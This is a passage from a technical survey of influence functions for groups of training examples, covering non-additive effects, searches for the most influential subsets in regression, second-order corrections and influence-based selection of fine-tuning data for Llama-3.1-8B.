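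The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence. The most prolific worker wrote 35,000 examples and had negative influence, but Koh and colleagues interpret this inconsistently. In the main text, they write that retraining without those examples made overall test performance worse. In the appendix, they write that the worker improved performance on fiction and lowered it on many other genres, which suggests that removing the worker's examples should help overall. Other workers also had a positive influence on some genres and a negative influence on the rest.

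### How rankings can hide non-additive effects

A high rank correlation doesn't mean that effects are additive, because the correlation would be 1 even if every true effect were three times the influence sum.

This can happen when a random quarter of the Diabetes data is removed. The model has 128 coefficients, including the intercept, so the leverages sum to at most 128. The average leverage among 20,000 patients is therefore below 0.0065, and the correction to a typical individual estimate is less than 1%. But a random quarter of the patients accounts for about a quarter of the curvature in every direction, so the Newton step for removing them is about 1/0.75, or 1.33, times the influence sum. Nearly all of the extra third is non-additive. The factor is about the same for every random group of that size, so it hardly changes their ranking.

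Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, tested how well influence predicts the size of a group's effect, as well as its rank. They removed random groups of 30% from Dogfish and predicted the change in loss on 100 test images. Influence ranked the groups accurately but predicted the sizes less accurately, as measured by R², which is 1 only when the predicted values match the reference values. Scaling each group's estimated change in the weights by a single factor, chosen to allow for the group's own curvature, raised the median R² to 0.891. Splitting each group into two clusters and scaling each cluster's contribution separately raised it to 0.945. The reference values came from minimising a related function that removes the group's loss and penalises changes to the model's outputs and weights, not from ordinary retraining.

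The largest groups in the 2019 test were 100 times the size of the smallest, and most groups came from the extremes of predicted influence on some test point. Both choices spread out the effects, which may also have made them easier to rank. Koh and colleagues partly guarded against this by including small groups with both high and low average influence.

All the models were convex, and Koh and colleagues left open whether the findings hold for neural networks. Tests from 2026 showed that first-order influence can fail on groups of similar examples (see the section on second-order corrections).

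### Rescaled influence functions

The Newton step is accurate, but it takes a lot of computation and loses the convenient additivity of influence estimates. Rubinstein and Hopkins proposed a compromise in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, which is to take a separate Newton step for each example, as if it were the only one removed, and add up the results. In logistic regression, this means dividing each example's influence estimate by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is its weighted leverage. The estimate for a group is still a sum over its members, and the same inverse Hessian can be used for every group.

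The correction leaves out interactions. Huang and colleagues had already described the same sum in 2024 as Additive One-step Newton. *Newfluence* (2025) derives a similar correction for removing a single training example when the model has many features relative to its number of training examples.

The rescaled sums came close to the true effects when Rubinstein and Hopkins removed up to 5% of the data. They show the improvement over plain influence in scatter plots but give no overall figure. The improvement depends on the number of examples per feature. On a set of film reviews, plain influence and the rescaled version agreed when examples far outnumbered features. As they cut the number of reviews, plain influence became less accurate but the rescaled version did not. On Dogfish, plain influence was accurate only with a strong penalty.

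They also tested the removal of a single harmful example. They gave a test image the wrong label, added it to the training set and predicted how removing it would change the model's output for that same image. Influence tended to underestimate the change, and the rescaled estimate was much closer. Such an example can have high leverage, which makes plain influence least reliable for the kind of example that someone looking for bad data wants to find.

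Rubinstein and Hopkins use the correction to explain the 2019 findings. The factor 1/(1 − hᵢ) is always above 1, which explains the underestimates. If it is similar for most examples, the influence sums are roughly proportional to the rescaled sums, which explains the good rankings. When the factors differ, the rankings can be wrong, as happened on a dataset of 9,600 cat and dog photos with 2,048 features each. There, the relation between influence and the true effect depended on how the removed examples were chosen, and influence ranked groups in the wrong order. The rescaled estimates remained accurate.

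This explanation works for datasets with many features for each example, such as Enron and Dogfish, but it can't account for a large shortfall on random groups in Diabetes, where the individual corrections are tiny.

### When interactions outweigh individual errors

In their second paper, Rubinstein and Hopkins work out how the errors grow with the size of the group. They assume logistic regression on n examples with d independent, normally distributed features, and remove k examples at random. Both k and d must be much smaller than √n. The average errors in the estimated weights, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, are as follows.

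| Quantity | Typical size |
|---|---|
| True weights minus Newton estimate | kd/n² |
| Newton estimate minus influence estimate | (k^(1/2)d^(3/2) + k^(3/2)d^(1/2))/n² |

Removing the group changes the weights by about √(kd)/n. Relative to that change, the error of the Newton step is about √(kd)/n, and the gap between the Newton step and the influence estimate is about (d + k)/n. If d is 100 times k, the Newton error is about a tenth of the influence error. This answers the question that the 2019 bounds left open, at least for this simple kind of data.

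The d/n term in the gap comes from leverage, which averages roughly d/n, and dividing by 1 − hᵢ removes this term. The k/n term comes from interactions. So for random groups, errors in the individual estimates dominate when the group has fewer members than the model has features, and the non-additive part dominates when the group has more.

Rescaling each example separately leaves the second term in place. Rubinstein and Hopkins correct for that term by multiplying the whole sum by n/(n − k). The average of n numbers shows why this works. Removing k of them changes the average by the sum of the removed numbers' residuals divided by n − k, whereas the influence estimate divides the same sum by n. The factor is only 1.05 when 5% of the data is removed, the largest removal in their first paper, but 1.33 at 25%, the largest in the 2019 test.

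They tested the double correction on 65,536 artificial examples and on the film reviews. For random removals, the double correction and the Newton step were both far more accurate than plain influence or the single correction, especially for large groups. The new factor depends on group size, so the estimate is no longer strictly additive, but groups of equal size are still ranked in the same order.

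For the worst group of k examples, the theory shows no clear advantage for the Newton step over influence once k exceeds d, because the Newton step's error and its difference from the influence estimate both grow like k²/n². The factor n/(n − k) also relies on the assumption that removing the group reduces the curvature by the same proportion in every direction. Removing a set of near-duplicates reduces it mostly in one direction, but a correction that depends only on the number of examples is the same for that set as for a random group of the same size.

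## Searching for the set whose removal changes the result most

Hu and colleagues use the name most influential subset selection for the problem of finding the k training examples whose joint removal changes the target function most. In the tests so far, the group was given and only the effect of removing it had to be predicted. A related problem is to find the fewest examples whose removal would overturn a conclusion, for instance by turning a positive regression coefficient negative. Economists do this to check whether a result depends on a handful of people in the sample.

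Trying every set is infeasible. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) point out in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* that a dataset of 400 examples has about a billion sets of four, so rerunning a one-second analysis without each set would take 33 years. For sets of 16 from 16,500 examples, Huang and colleagues estimate that it would take more than 10⁴⁶ years.

A search is also a harder test of additive estimates than a random sample of groups. The sets with the largest true effects often have the largest non-additive parts, so an estimate can be accurate for nearly all sets and badly wrong about the maximum. In the earlier example of 1,000 scattered points and a distant cluster of ten, removing the cluster reverses the slope, and the additive estimate has a huge error for that set. But there are about 3 × 10²³ ways to pick ten of these points, so a random sample of groups would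 almost never include the whole cluster, and the error would not lower a correlation measured on the sample.

### Adding up influence scores

Broderick and colleagues proposed the simplest search. They compute an influence estimate for every example, sort the examples, take the top k and add up their estimates. This requires fitting the model only once and works for many kinds of statistical model.

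Refitting the model once without the chosen set gives the exact change from removing that set, which is a lower bound on the largest possible change. If the refit overturns the conclusion, the conclusion is fragile, even if the scores used to choose the set were inaccurate. If it doesn't, another set may still overturn it.

One of their examples is an experiment in Oregon, where a lottery gave low-income adults the chance to sign up for public health insurance. Winning the lottery raised the share of people who rated their health as better than poor by 2.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5. Dropping 156 people, or 0.67% of the sample, changed the estimate to −0.1 points. Dropping 224 people, or 0.96%, changed it to −0.9 points, a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction.

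A trial of small loans in Mexico was even more sensitive. Among about 16,500 households, the estimated effect of access to loans on business profits was −4.55 dollars per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. Dropping one household, which had an influence estimate of 4.95, changed the result to +0.40, as predicted. Dropping 15 households changed it to +7.03, with a standard error of 2.55.

Interactions barely affect the Mexican result. The regression compares the average profits of two groups, so each household's leverage is one divided by the size of its group. Each group has about 8,000 households, so removing 15 from one group multiplies the influence sum by 8,000/7,985, or about 1.002.

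Results can be fragile even when the model is correct and the data contain no outliers. Broderick and colleagues calculate that, if the influence scores follow a normal distribution, dropping the most influential 1% of examples moves the estimate by about 0.027σ, where the standard error is σ/√n. That shift is 2.7 standard errors with 10,000 examples and 27 with a million, because more data reduces the standard error but not the effect of dropping a fixed share of the examples.

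The error of the additive method provably becomes small as the removed share shrinks, but the constants in the bound are too loose to use in practice. The method is least reliable when a small share of the examples accounts for a large share of the curvature.

### When exact individual effects select the wrong set

Influence estimates ignore leverage, so they can miss the single most influential example. Computing each example's exact effect avoids this error, but choosing the examples with the largest effects can still give the wrong set.

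For example, suppose a regression with one feature and no intercept has six training points: two identical points A, two identical points B, and two others whose removal lowers the slope. The sum of x² over all six points is 20, including 8 from each A and 1 from each B. The product of x and the residual r is 12 for each A and 36 for each B. As before, removing points changes the slope by the sum of xr over the removed points divided by the sum of x² over the rest. Removing one A raises the slope by 12/12, or 1, and removing one B raises it by 36/19, or 1.89.

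| Pair removed | Sum of individual effects | Group effect |
|---|---|---|
| Both Bs | 3.79 | 72/18 = 4.00 |
| One A and one B | 2.89 | 48/11 = 4.36 |
| Both As | 2.00 | 24/4 = 6.00 |

The sums rank the pairs in the reverse of the correct order. Removing either A alone has a modest effect because its copy keeps the line in place.

This is a case of amplification. Hu and colleagues prove that, for any two clusters of copies with different leverages, some choice of labels and test input makes the additive search pick the wrong cluster. Cancellation can also mislead the search. For any two points with nonzero cross-leverage, some choice of labels and test input gives them the two largest individual effects, even though removing both changes the result less than removing only one. The earlier line through 20 points had such a pair, with one point at each end. These proofs don't show that such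 failures are common, because the labels and test input are chosen to produce them.

Influence scores cannot rank examples for some target functions. If the target is the training loss, for example, its gradient is zero at the trained parameters, so every example gets a score of zero.

### Refitting after each removal

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma, 2021) adapts an old delete-and-refit method from statistics to search for influential sets. Its adaptive greedy algorithm computes the effect of removing each remaining example, removes the one with the largest effect and refits the model, repeating until it has removed k examples or overturned the conclusion.

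In a 2022 version, Kuschnig and colleagues also describe a compromise that takes less computation. It keeps the original ranking but computes the joint effect of the top M examples exactly, using a binary search to find the smallest M that overturns the conclusion. This corrects the predicted size of the effect but not the choice of examples. In the six-point example, it would correctly report an effect of 4 for the two Bs but would never evaluate the two As.

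Refitting solves the cancellation problem in the 20-point example. Once the left point is gone, removing the right point lowers the prediction, so the algorithm leaves it in. Hu and colleagues prove that in their cancellation setting, the algorithm finds the best pair whenever that pair includes the most influential single point. After the first removal, each remaining point's new individual effect equals the effect of removing both points minus the effect of the first removal, so the point with the largest new effect is the best partner for the first.

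The first step can go wrong, though. In the six-point example, the algorithm removes a B first, because 1.89 is more than 1. It then removes an A, for a total of 4.36. That is more than the additive search achieves but less than the 6 from removing both As, and the algorithm can't put the B back. Hu and colleagues point out that it fails in their amplification setting for the same reason. Konrad and Kuschnig call the general problem non-nestedness, meaning that the best set of one size need not contain the best smaller set.

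### Tests on regression, tabular data and MNIST

Hu and colleagues compared the additive and adaptive searches on three real datasets, with 50 test points each.

| Dataset | Model | Training examples | Target function | Score for each example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of concrete | Linear regression | 980 | Prediction | Exact individual effect |
| Waveforms of two classes | Logistic regression | 3,204 | Log-odds of the correct class | Influence estimate |
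| MNIST digits | Neural network with 128 hidden units | 5,000 | Log-odds of the correct class | Influence estimate |

Hu and colleagues used both searches to select sets of various sizes for each test point, then retrained the model without each set. Removing the sets chosen by the adaptive search had the larger average effect on all three datasets and at every set size, and it had the larger effect on more of the individual test points. When they repeated the MNIST comparison with five random seeds, the adaptive search still did better, although the margin varied.

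The concrete data give the clearest evidence about interactions because both searches used exact individual effects there, so the whole advantage came from accounting for earlier removals. In the two classification tests, refitting also stops errors in the influence estimates from building up as the model changes. None of the tests measured how close either search came to the best possible set.

The benefit of refitting depended on set size in an artificial dataset of 1,000 examples, which included two clusters of 50 whose labels were wrong in opposite directions. The two searches performed about equally well for sets of up to 50 examples. For larger sets, the adaptive search did clearly better, because the original scores were no longer accurate once a whole cluster had been removed.

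### Outliers and small clusters that additive searches miss

Huang and colleagues tested whether each method could find a set of at most about 1% of the data whose removal reverses the sign of a regression coefficient. A method failed if such a set existed but refitting without the set it chose did not reverse the sign.

| Data | Removal that reverses the sign | Coefficient before and after | Influence scores | Exact individual effects | Exact effects with refitting |
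|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, one extreme outlier | 1 of 1,001 | about 1, about −1 | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Simulated, distant cluster | 10 of 1,010 | 0.52, −0.99 | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Simulated, little variation outside the cluster | 10 of 1,010 | 7.40, −1.04 | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Activity of two genes in mouse cells | 172 of 65,539 | 0.536, −0.003 | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
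| House prices and pool area | 3 of 340 | 207.78, −6.66 | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Body measurements of sparrows | 1 of about 130 | −0.69, 0.399 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The extreme outlier has a leverage close to 1, so its residual and influence estimate are both tiny. Exact individual effects correct for leverage, so they succeed.

That correction is not enough for clusters. In the simulated clusters, both additive methods selected a mixture of cluster points and ordinary points, and the remaining cluster points kept the sign from changing. The gene data have a similar weakness. The predictor gene had a reading of zero in 99.5% of the cells, so about 330 cells supply most of the information about the slope.

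Refitting with exact effects was the only method to pass every test, and Huang and colleagues could make it fail only on data built for that purpose. But the tests are lenient in that a method passes if it finds any small set that reverses the sign, even if another set of the same size would have a larger effect.

### An exact search for one coefficient

Konrad and Kuschnig have since found a fast way to identify the set whose removal changes a single regression coefficient most. The effect in the six-point example is a ratio, which can be written W/G. W and G are each additive, although their ratio is not. An effect is greater than some number η exactly when W − ηG is positive, and W − ηG can be maximised by scoring each point separately.

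The algorithm gives each point the score xr + ηx², selects the k points with the highest scores, and uses the true effect of removing them as the next η. It stops when the set no longer changes. In the six-point example it works as follows:

1. With η = 0, each B scores 36 and each A scores 12. The algorithm selects the two Bs, whose joint effect is 4.
2. With η = 4, each B scores 40 and each A scores 44. It selects the two As, whose joint effect is 6.
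3. With η = 6, each B scores 42 and each A scores 60. The set stays the same, so the search ends.

Konrad and Kuschnig prove that this procedure always finds the best set. In their speed tests it took at most six rounds, and it selected 100,000 points from a million in less than 0.2 seconds.

The guarantee covers a narrow problem. When the regression has other features, the method first subtracts their estimated contribution from both the outcome and the feature of interest, then holds these adjusted values fixed while it deletes points. The answer is exact for the adjusted data, but it may differ from the answer when the full regression is re-estimated after each deletion. The guarantee also does not extend to most nonlinear models, which have no such ratio.

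In seven trials of small loans, the adaptive search often came close to the largest possible effect, but it selected different households from those in the exact answers. In a trial in Mongolia, the decrease it found was much smaller than the largest possible one, and the gap never closed because the search couldn't reverse an early choice.

### Certifying that no small set exists

Proving that a result is robust requires an upper bound on the effect of removing any set of a given size, including sets that nobody has tried, so a failed search isn't enough. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) presents an efficient algorithm for computing such bounds. It produced the first useful ones for regressions with four or more features.

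Part of the calculation puts an upper bound on the length of the longest sum that any k vectors from a list can form. A greedy search provides a lower bound. On real data the two bounds were usually very close, so for this part of the problem no set could be much worse than the one the search found. The greedy search also helps to diagnose weak data. In one study it showed that fewer than 0.5% of the households accounted for more than 80% of the variance in land ownership.

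Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, prove that under general conditions least squares is very probably robust to the removal of any k examples, provided that k is a vanishingly small share of the data. This is compatible with the finding of Broderick and colleagues, because they keep the removed share fixed as the dataset grows. Azar and colleagues attribute the fragility of results from several economic datasets to extreme outcomes or correlated samples. Fitting with the Huber loss, which limits the influence of large residuals, made those results considerably less sensitive to removals.

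A search picks the most extreme of a vast number of sets, so even a large maximum effect may be due to chance. *Testing Most Influential Sets* derives the distribution of the maximum effect under random sampling, which allows a formal test of whether an observed maximum is larger than expected by chance.

### Why greedy search has no general guarantee

Submodular functions have diminishing returns, meaning that adding an example to a set never gains more than adding it to a smaller subset of that set. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that if such a function is also zero for the empty set and never falls as the set grows, a greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the maximum, or about 63%.

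Removing examples often has increasing returns. In the six-point example, removing the first A raises the slope by 1, and removing the second raises it by another 5. Adding redundant examples has diminishing returns, so a guarantee for choosing which data to add may not hold for choosing which data to remove.

Hu and colleagues argue that the group effect is unlikely to be submodular even without duplicates. They approximate the effect in linear regression by a score for each example plus an interaction term for each pair. This approximation is submodular only if no pair has a positive interaction term. If the residuals are independent and symmetric around zero, the probability that no pair has one is at most (1/2)^(n/2) for an even number n of examples, which is less than one in a thousand for 20 examples. Because the approximation is closer to the true effect than the additive estimate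 is, they infer that the true effect is also unlikely to be submodular.

The 63% minimum does not apply without submodularity. In the six-point example, the adaptive search reaches 73% of the maximum. If the two As' share of the curvature rose toward 100%, the effect of removing both would grow without limit, while the effect of removing the pair the search selects would stay below 5. The search could therefore achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the maximum.

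### The cost of refitting

Refitting a linear regression is fast enough that there is little reason to avoid it. Huang and colleagues timed the search on 75,000 simulated examples with 50 features. It took 0.03 seconds with influence scores, 0.05 seconds with exact individual effects, and 76 seconds with exact effects and refitting. A competing method that solves a series of optimisation problems took almost an hour.

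The search takes much more computation with neural networks. For the MNIST test, Hu and colleagues averaged the results of five networks to reduce noise. Removing 50 images one at a time for each of 50 test images would have required 12,500 training runs. They cut this to 2,500 by removing five images per step. They also continued training from the previous network, which took 8 passes through the data instead of 30. The experiment still took about 28 hours on one graphics processor, compared with less than 20 seconds for the linear regression.

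The search removes five images per step and adds up the scores within each batch, so it ignores interactions among those five images and can miss a small cluster that affects the result only when removed as a whole.

When retraining a model many times would take too much compute, the additive search followed by a single retraining is still useful, because a large change after retraining is evidence that the result is fragile. The scores can come from a datamodel instead of influence functions, as in the CIFAR-10 image removals described in a later section.

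## Second-order corrections to group influence

Refitting after each removal accounts for interactions but takes too much computation for most neural networks. Second-order corrections need only the one trained model. They add terms for pairs of removed examples to the group's influence estimate.

The influence estimate uses two linear approximations, one for how far the parameters move when a group is removed from the training set and one for how the target function responds to that movement. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2020) improved the first, and Heo and colleagues improved the second.

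### Deriving the two corrections

Suppose the group A loses its weight gradually, from t = 0, when all of it is present, to t = 1, when all of it is gone. Let L be the total training loss and L_A the group's part of it. At each t, the best parameters θ(t) satisfy

∇L(θ) − t∇L_A(θ) = 0.

As before, H is the Hessian of the total loss, H_A is the part of it that comes from the group, and g_A is the sum of the group's gradients. Differentiating the equation once gives the speed at which the parameters start to move, u = H⁻¹g_A. Influence functions assume that this speed stays constant until t = 1, so u is also their estimate of the whole movement. Differentiating again gives the acceleration at the start:

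θ″ = H⁻¹(2H_A u − T[u, u]).

T contains the third derivatives of the training loss, and T[u, u] reflects how the curvature changes as the parameters move. The term H_A u appears twice because the group takes its curvature with it and because its gradients change along the way. A second-order Taylor expansion adds half the acceleration to the speed:

θ(1) − θ(0) ≈ u + H⁻¹H_A u − ½H⁻¹T[u, u].

*A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Jordan and Broderick, 2019) derives this expansion for any change in the weights of the training examples and gives a recursive procedure for the higher-order terms. The method factorises H once, and each new set of weights then requires only products with vectors.

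Basu and colleagues leave out the term with T, which is zero for squared error. The remaining terms, u + H⁻¹H_A u, are the first two terms of the series for the exact effect in least squares and for the Newton step in other models.

The Newton step also ignores T, so its error indicates how much this omission matters. The error rates that Rubinstein and Hopkins derived for logistic regression imply that the omission matters little for random groups when the group size and the number of features are very different. For the worst large groups, the omitted term can be as large as the remaining term.

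The second approximation concerns the target function f. If the parameters move by δ, then

f(θ̂ + δ) − f(θ̂) ≈ ∇fᵀδ + ½δᵀH_f δ,

where H_f is the Hessian of the target function. Influence functions keep only the first term. Heo and colleagues keep both but use the uncorrected movement u for δ. Without T, the full second-order estimate has three parts.

| Part | Formula | Zero whenever |
|---|---|---|
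| Influence estimate | ∇fᵀu | the target's gradient is zero |
| Parameter-side correction | ∇fᵀH⁻¹H_A u | the target's gradient is zero |
| Target-side correction | ½uᵀH_f u | the target is linear in the parameters |

Both corrections are sums over pairs of group members, because H_A and u are sums over members. A pair i, j contributes ∇fᵀH⁻¹Hᵢuⱼ to the parameter-side correction and ½uᵢᵀH_f uⱼ to the target-side one. The terms with i = j correct the individual estimates, and those with i ≠ j estimate the non-additive part. Basu and colleagues split their 2020 estimator into an additive term and a term with pairwise dependencies, although Heo and colleagues write that it has no comparable pairwise structure.

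### A test on five copies of one point

In the earlier example of five copies with leverage 0.1, the influence sum is 5 and the exact group effect is 10. The parameter-side correction multiplies the influence sum by 1 + 5 × 0.1, which gives 7.5. The target-side correction leaves the estimate at 5 because a prediction in linear regression is a linear function of the coefficients.

The parameter-side correction adds 2.5, of which 0.5 comes from the five terms with i = j and 2.0 from the twenty terms that pair different copies. The true errors are 0.56 in the individual estimates and 4.44 in the non-additive part, so the correction recovers 90% of the individual error but only 45% of the non-additive part.

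The outcome changes if the target function is the squared error on the test point. Suppose removing the copies raises the prediction by 10, and the prediction was either exactly right or 10 too low beforehand.

| Target function | Exact effect | Influence | With parameter-side correction | With target-side correction | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Squared error, prediction right at first | 100 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
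| Squared error, prediction 10 too low at first | −100 | −100 | −150 | −75 | −125 |

Neither correction can replace the other. When the prediction is initially correct, the gradient of the squared error is zero, so influence and the parameter-side correction are both zero however far the prediction moves. Only the target-side correction is nonzero, and it gives a quarter of the true change in squared error because it squares a movement that is half the true size.

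In the last row, influence is exactly right only because two errors cancel. It underestimates the movement of the prediction by half, but it also assumes that the squared error keeps falling at its initial rate, which is twice the true average. Each correction removes one of these errors, so the estimate gets worse, and applying both doesn't make it exact again. Moving the parameters by the corrected amount and computing the squared error there works better, and gives −93.75 in the last row and 56.25 in the middle one.

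The last row also shows that the two corrections can have opposite signs. Removing the copies lowers the test error. The parameter-side correction increases this predicted benefit, and the target-side correction reduces it.

Neither correction helps much with the masked clusters described earlier. If a group supplies a share s of the curvature in the relevant direction, the parameter-side correction recovers a fraction 1 − s of the shortfall, which is half at s = 0.5 but only a tenth at s = 0.9. For five copies that supply 95% of the curvature, the exact effect is 100 and the corrected estimate is 9.75.

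### The parameter-side estimator on linear models

Basu and colleagues use a slightly different path from the one above. As the group loses weight, the remaining examples gain weight, so that the total stays the same. Multiplying all the weights by one number doesn't move the minimum of a loss without a penalty, so the path still ends at the retrained model. It does change the second-order estimate of the movement, which becomes

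[(1 − 2p)u + H⁻¹H_A u] / (1 − p)²,

where p is the share of training examples in the group. When p is close to zero, this is u + H⁻¹H_A u again, so it gives 7.5 for five copies that are a tiny share of the examples but supply half the curvature.

The extra factors matter for large random groups. A random group containing a fraction p of the examples has about the same fraction of the curvature in every direction, so the formula reduces to u/(1 − p), the full Newton step. With 60% of the data removed, the formula gives 2.5u, while the version without the extra factors gives 1.6u. The formula gives the exact effect in the earlier average of ten numbers, where the five 1s are half the examples and contribute half the curvature.

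They tested the estimator on logistic regression, using the MNIST digits and 10,000 artificial points with five features each. Groups ranged from 1.6% to 60% of the training data. Some were random, and others, which they call coherent, came from a single class. They retrained the model without each group and recorded the change in loss on a test example, usually one that the model had misclassified. They measured the Pearson correlation between the estimated and true effects, which is 1 when plotting one against the other gives a rising straight line.

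The correction made little difference for small random groups. On MNIST, it nearly always raised the correlation by more than 40% once random groups exceeded 36% of the training data. It raised the correlation by at least 15% for coherent groups of every size, because removing similar examples moves the parameters a long way in one direction. On the artificial data, the estimates stayed close to the true effects even when 60% of the points were removed.

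The correction requires solving one more linear system with H. For groups of up to 20% of the MNIST data, this raised the average time per group from 16.7 to 28.2 seconds, which is still much faster than retraining.

Basu and colleagues also used the second-order estimator to search for the most influential group. Because the estimator includes pairwise terms, ranking examples individually no longer finds that group, so they relaxed the search into a continuous optimisation problem. On 20,000 artificial points, the groups it found had a larger estimated influence than those from an additive ranking, especially when the groups were large. But they measured influence with the same second-order estimate that the search was designed to maximise, so the result doesn't show that removing these groups would change a retrained model more.

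### Failure on neural networks

The same study included a small neural network with two hidden layers, also trained on MNIST. For groups of 10% to 50% of the data, the first-order and second-order estimates were both too small, and neither correlated significantly with the effect of retraining. The second-order estimate was only slightly better.

Basu and colleagues give two reasons why the second-order correction may be inaccurate for neural networks. The derivation assumes a convex loss, but the Hessian of a neural network can have negative eigenvalues, so they had to add a constant to its diagonal before inverting it. Removing a large group also moves the network's parameters far from their original values, and derivatives taken at those values may no longer describe the loss.

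Heo and colleagues add that in a non-convex model the best parameters may not change smoothly as the group loses weight, which makes the second derivative of θ(t) unreliable. They argue for correcting the target side instead, since a held-out loss is usually a smooth function of the parameters. But their estimate still relies on the first derivative of θ(t), so it avoids only part of the problem.

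### The sign of the pairwise term

For two examples a and b, the target-side interaction is κ(a, b) = u_aᵀH_f u_b. Here u_a and u_b are the parameter changes that influence functions predict for removing each example, and H_f is the Hessian of the target function. If the target function curves upward in every direction, κ is positive when the two changes are similar and negative when they are opposed, with similarity weighted by H_f.

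In logistic regression with two classes, Heo and colleagues prove that κ is a product of three factors:

κ(a, b) = (σ_a − y_a)(σ_b − y_b)⟨x_a, x_b⟩.

Here y is the label, 0 or 1, and σ is the model's predicted probability of class 1. The last factor measures the similarity of the two inputs, weighted by the curvature of the training loss and the target. The first two factors have the same sign exactly when the labels agree, so among pairs with positive similarity, κ is positive for same-class pairs and negative for different-class pairs.

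Suppose the model assigns label 1 a probability of 0.6 for each of two nearly identical inputs. If both have label 1, the product of their label factors is (−0.4)(−0.4) = 0.16. If one has label 1 and the other has label 0, the product is (−0.4)(0.6) = −0.24. Removing two similar examples with the same label moves the decision boundary twice in the same direction. If their labels differ, the second removal largely reverses the effect of the first.

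When the target is a test loss, a positive κ means that the change in loss from removing both examples is greater than the sum of the changes from removing each one alone. If both examples are helpful, a positive κ means that they are redundant, and a negative κ means that they are complementary. The negative case fits the common observation that similar examples from different classes jointly determine where the decision boundary lies. If both examples are harmful, a positive κ means that removing both lowers the loss by less than the sum of the separate reductions.

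The result extends to neural networks, where the gradients of the outputs with respect to the parameters replace the inputs. It also covers more than two classes, but the two kinds of interaction then differ in strength. Suppose the model gives each example a total probability δ of belonging to a wrong class, spread evenly over the wrong classes. With ten classes, the label factor is 1.11δ² for two examples of the same class and −0.12δ² for two examples of different classes, so redundancy is nine times as strong as complementarity for equally similar inputs. Examples that the model classifies with confidence barely interact, because their δ is small.

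Heo and colleagues checked the pattern by averaging κ over pairs of classes in three image classifiers. The averages were highest for pairs from the same class and lowest for visually similar examples from different classes.

They also offer κ as an explanation for Hu and colleagues' finding that additive estimates are too small for groups of similar examples. But κ can't explain that finding, because the target function there was a linear regression prediction, for which κ is always zero. The shortfall comes entirely from the estimated change in the parameters.

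### Six comparisons with retraining

Heo and colleagues tested the target-side correction on six combinations of dataset and model. They used logistic regression on MNIST, small neural networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and two regression tasks (concrete strength and Parkinson's symptoms), and a larger image network, ResNet-9, on CIFAR-10.

To make the interactions strong, they built each group from a random training example and the examples for which the model's outputs were most similar. Groups had 400 members, or 100 on the small concrete dataset. For each of 50 groups per combination, they retrained the model from scratch without the group and measured the change in average test loss. They then compared the ranking of the groups by true effect with the ranking by each estimate.

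Plain influence ranked the groups well on MNIST, but its correlation with retraining was close to zero on the harder tasks. Adding the target-side correction gave the highest correlation in all six cases and raised it by as much as 0.67. TRAK and TracIn, which also add up individual scores, did about as well as plain influence.

Adding the parameter-side correction of Basu and colleagues to plain influence gave unstable results. Adding it to the target-side correction either barely changed the correlation or lowered it substantially. The full second-order estimate, though more complete, was therefore never clearly better than the target-side correction alone.

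The choice of target probably favoured the target-side correction, so these results don't mean that the estimated movement of the parameters was already accurate. At the trained parameters the gradient of the average training loss is close to zero, and the gradient of the average test loss is often small too. Influence and the parameter-side correction are both multiplied by the test-loss gradient, so when it is small they are small as well, as in the middle row of the table for five copies. The test also measured only rankings, so a correction that made every estimate larger by the same factor would not improve the score.

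### Choosing fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B

The same correction can help choose which examples to add to a training set. When examples are added instead of removed, the influence estimate changes sign but the interaction term does not. An example therefore scores well if it is predicted to lower the target loss by itself, and is penalized if its effect resembles that of examples already chosen. Heo and colleagues build the set greedily, repeatedly adding the example with the best current score and updating the penalties.

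The first experiments used small networks and selected sets from pools of 5,000 images from MNIST and FashionMNIST. Sets chosen by plain influence gave higher test loss than random sets, because the smaller sets came mostly from a few classes. Sets chosen with the target-side correction were about as varied as random ones and gave the lowest test loss of all the methods. The parameter-side correction improved on plain influence but was still worse than random choice at most set sizes.

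The larger test used Llama-3.1-8B, a language model Meta released in 2024. For each of seven tasks, each method selected 13,534 (5%) of about 270,000 examples of instructions and responses. Heo and colleagues then fine-tuned the original model on each selection and averaged the scores over five random seeds.

| Task | Random choice | Additive influence | With target-side correction |
|---|---|---|---|
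| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.75 | 19.35 | 52.69 |
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 24.65 | 20.63 | 30.94 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 90.03 | 88.72 | 90.44 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 56.46 | 48.66 | 63.43 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 77.50 | 77.38 | 79.39 |
| ECQA (common sense) | 69.85 | 69.52 | 71.17 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 75.76 | 76.92 | 79.87 |
| **Average** | **63.00** | **57.31** | **66.85** |

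Additive influence did worse than random choice on six of the seven tasks, while the corrected version did better on all seven. Half of the corrected version's lead over additive influence comes from GSM8K. Without that task, the averages are 65.71 for random choice, 63.64 for additive influence and 69.21 for the corrected version.

Random choice also beat three other selection methods, which had averages between 61.09 and 61.82. The corrected method came first on only five tasks. On GSM8K, two methods that pick the examples most similar to the task's own problems scored about 58. Heo and colleagues suggest this is because GSM8K problems are so alike that near-identical examples are the most useful for training.

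The correction adds very little computation. Additive influence and the corrected version each took about 31 hours on one graphics processor, nearly all of it on steps they share. The greedy search added about 50 seconds per task.

Additive influence used the same gradients and starting model, so the comparison isolates the value of the interaction term for selecting examples. It is weaker evidence of the estimate's accuracy, because the formula predicts the effect of adding examples to an already trained model's data, whereas the experiment fine-tuned the original model on the selected examples alone.

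### The spread that a group estimate hides

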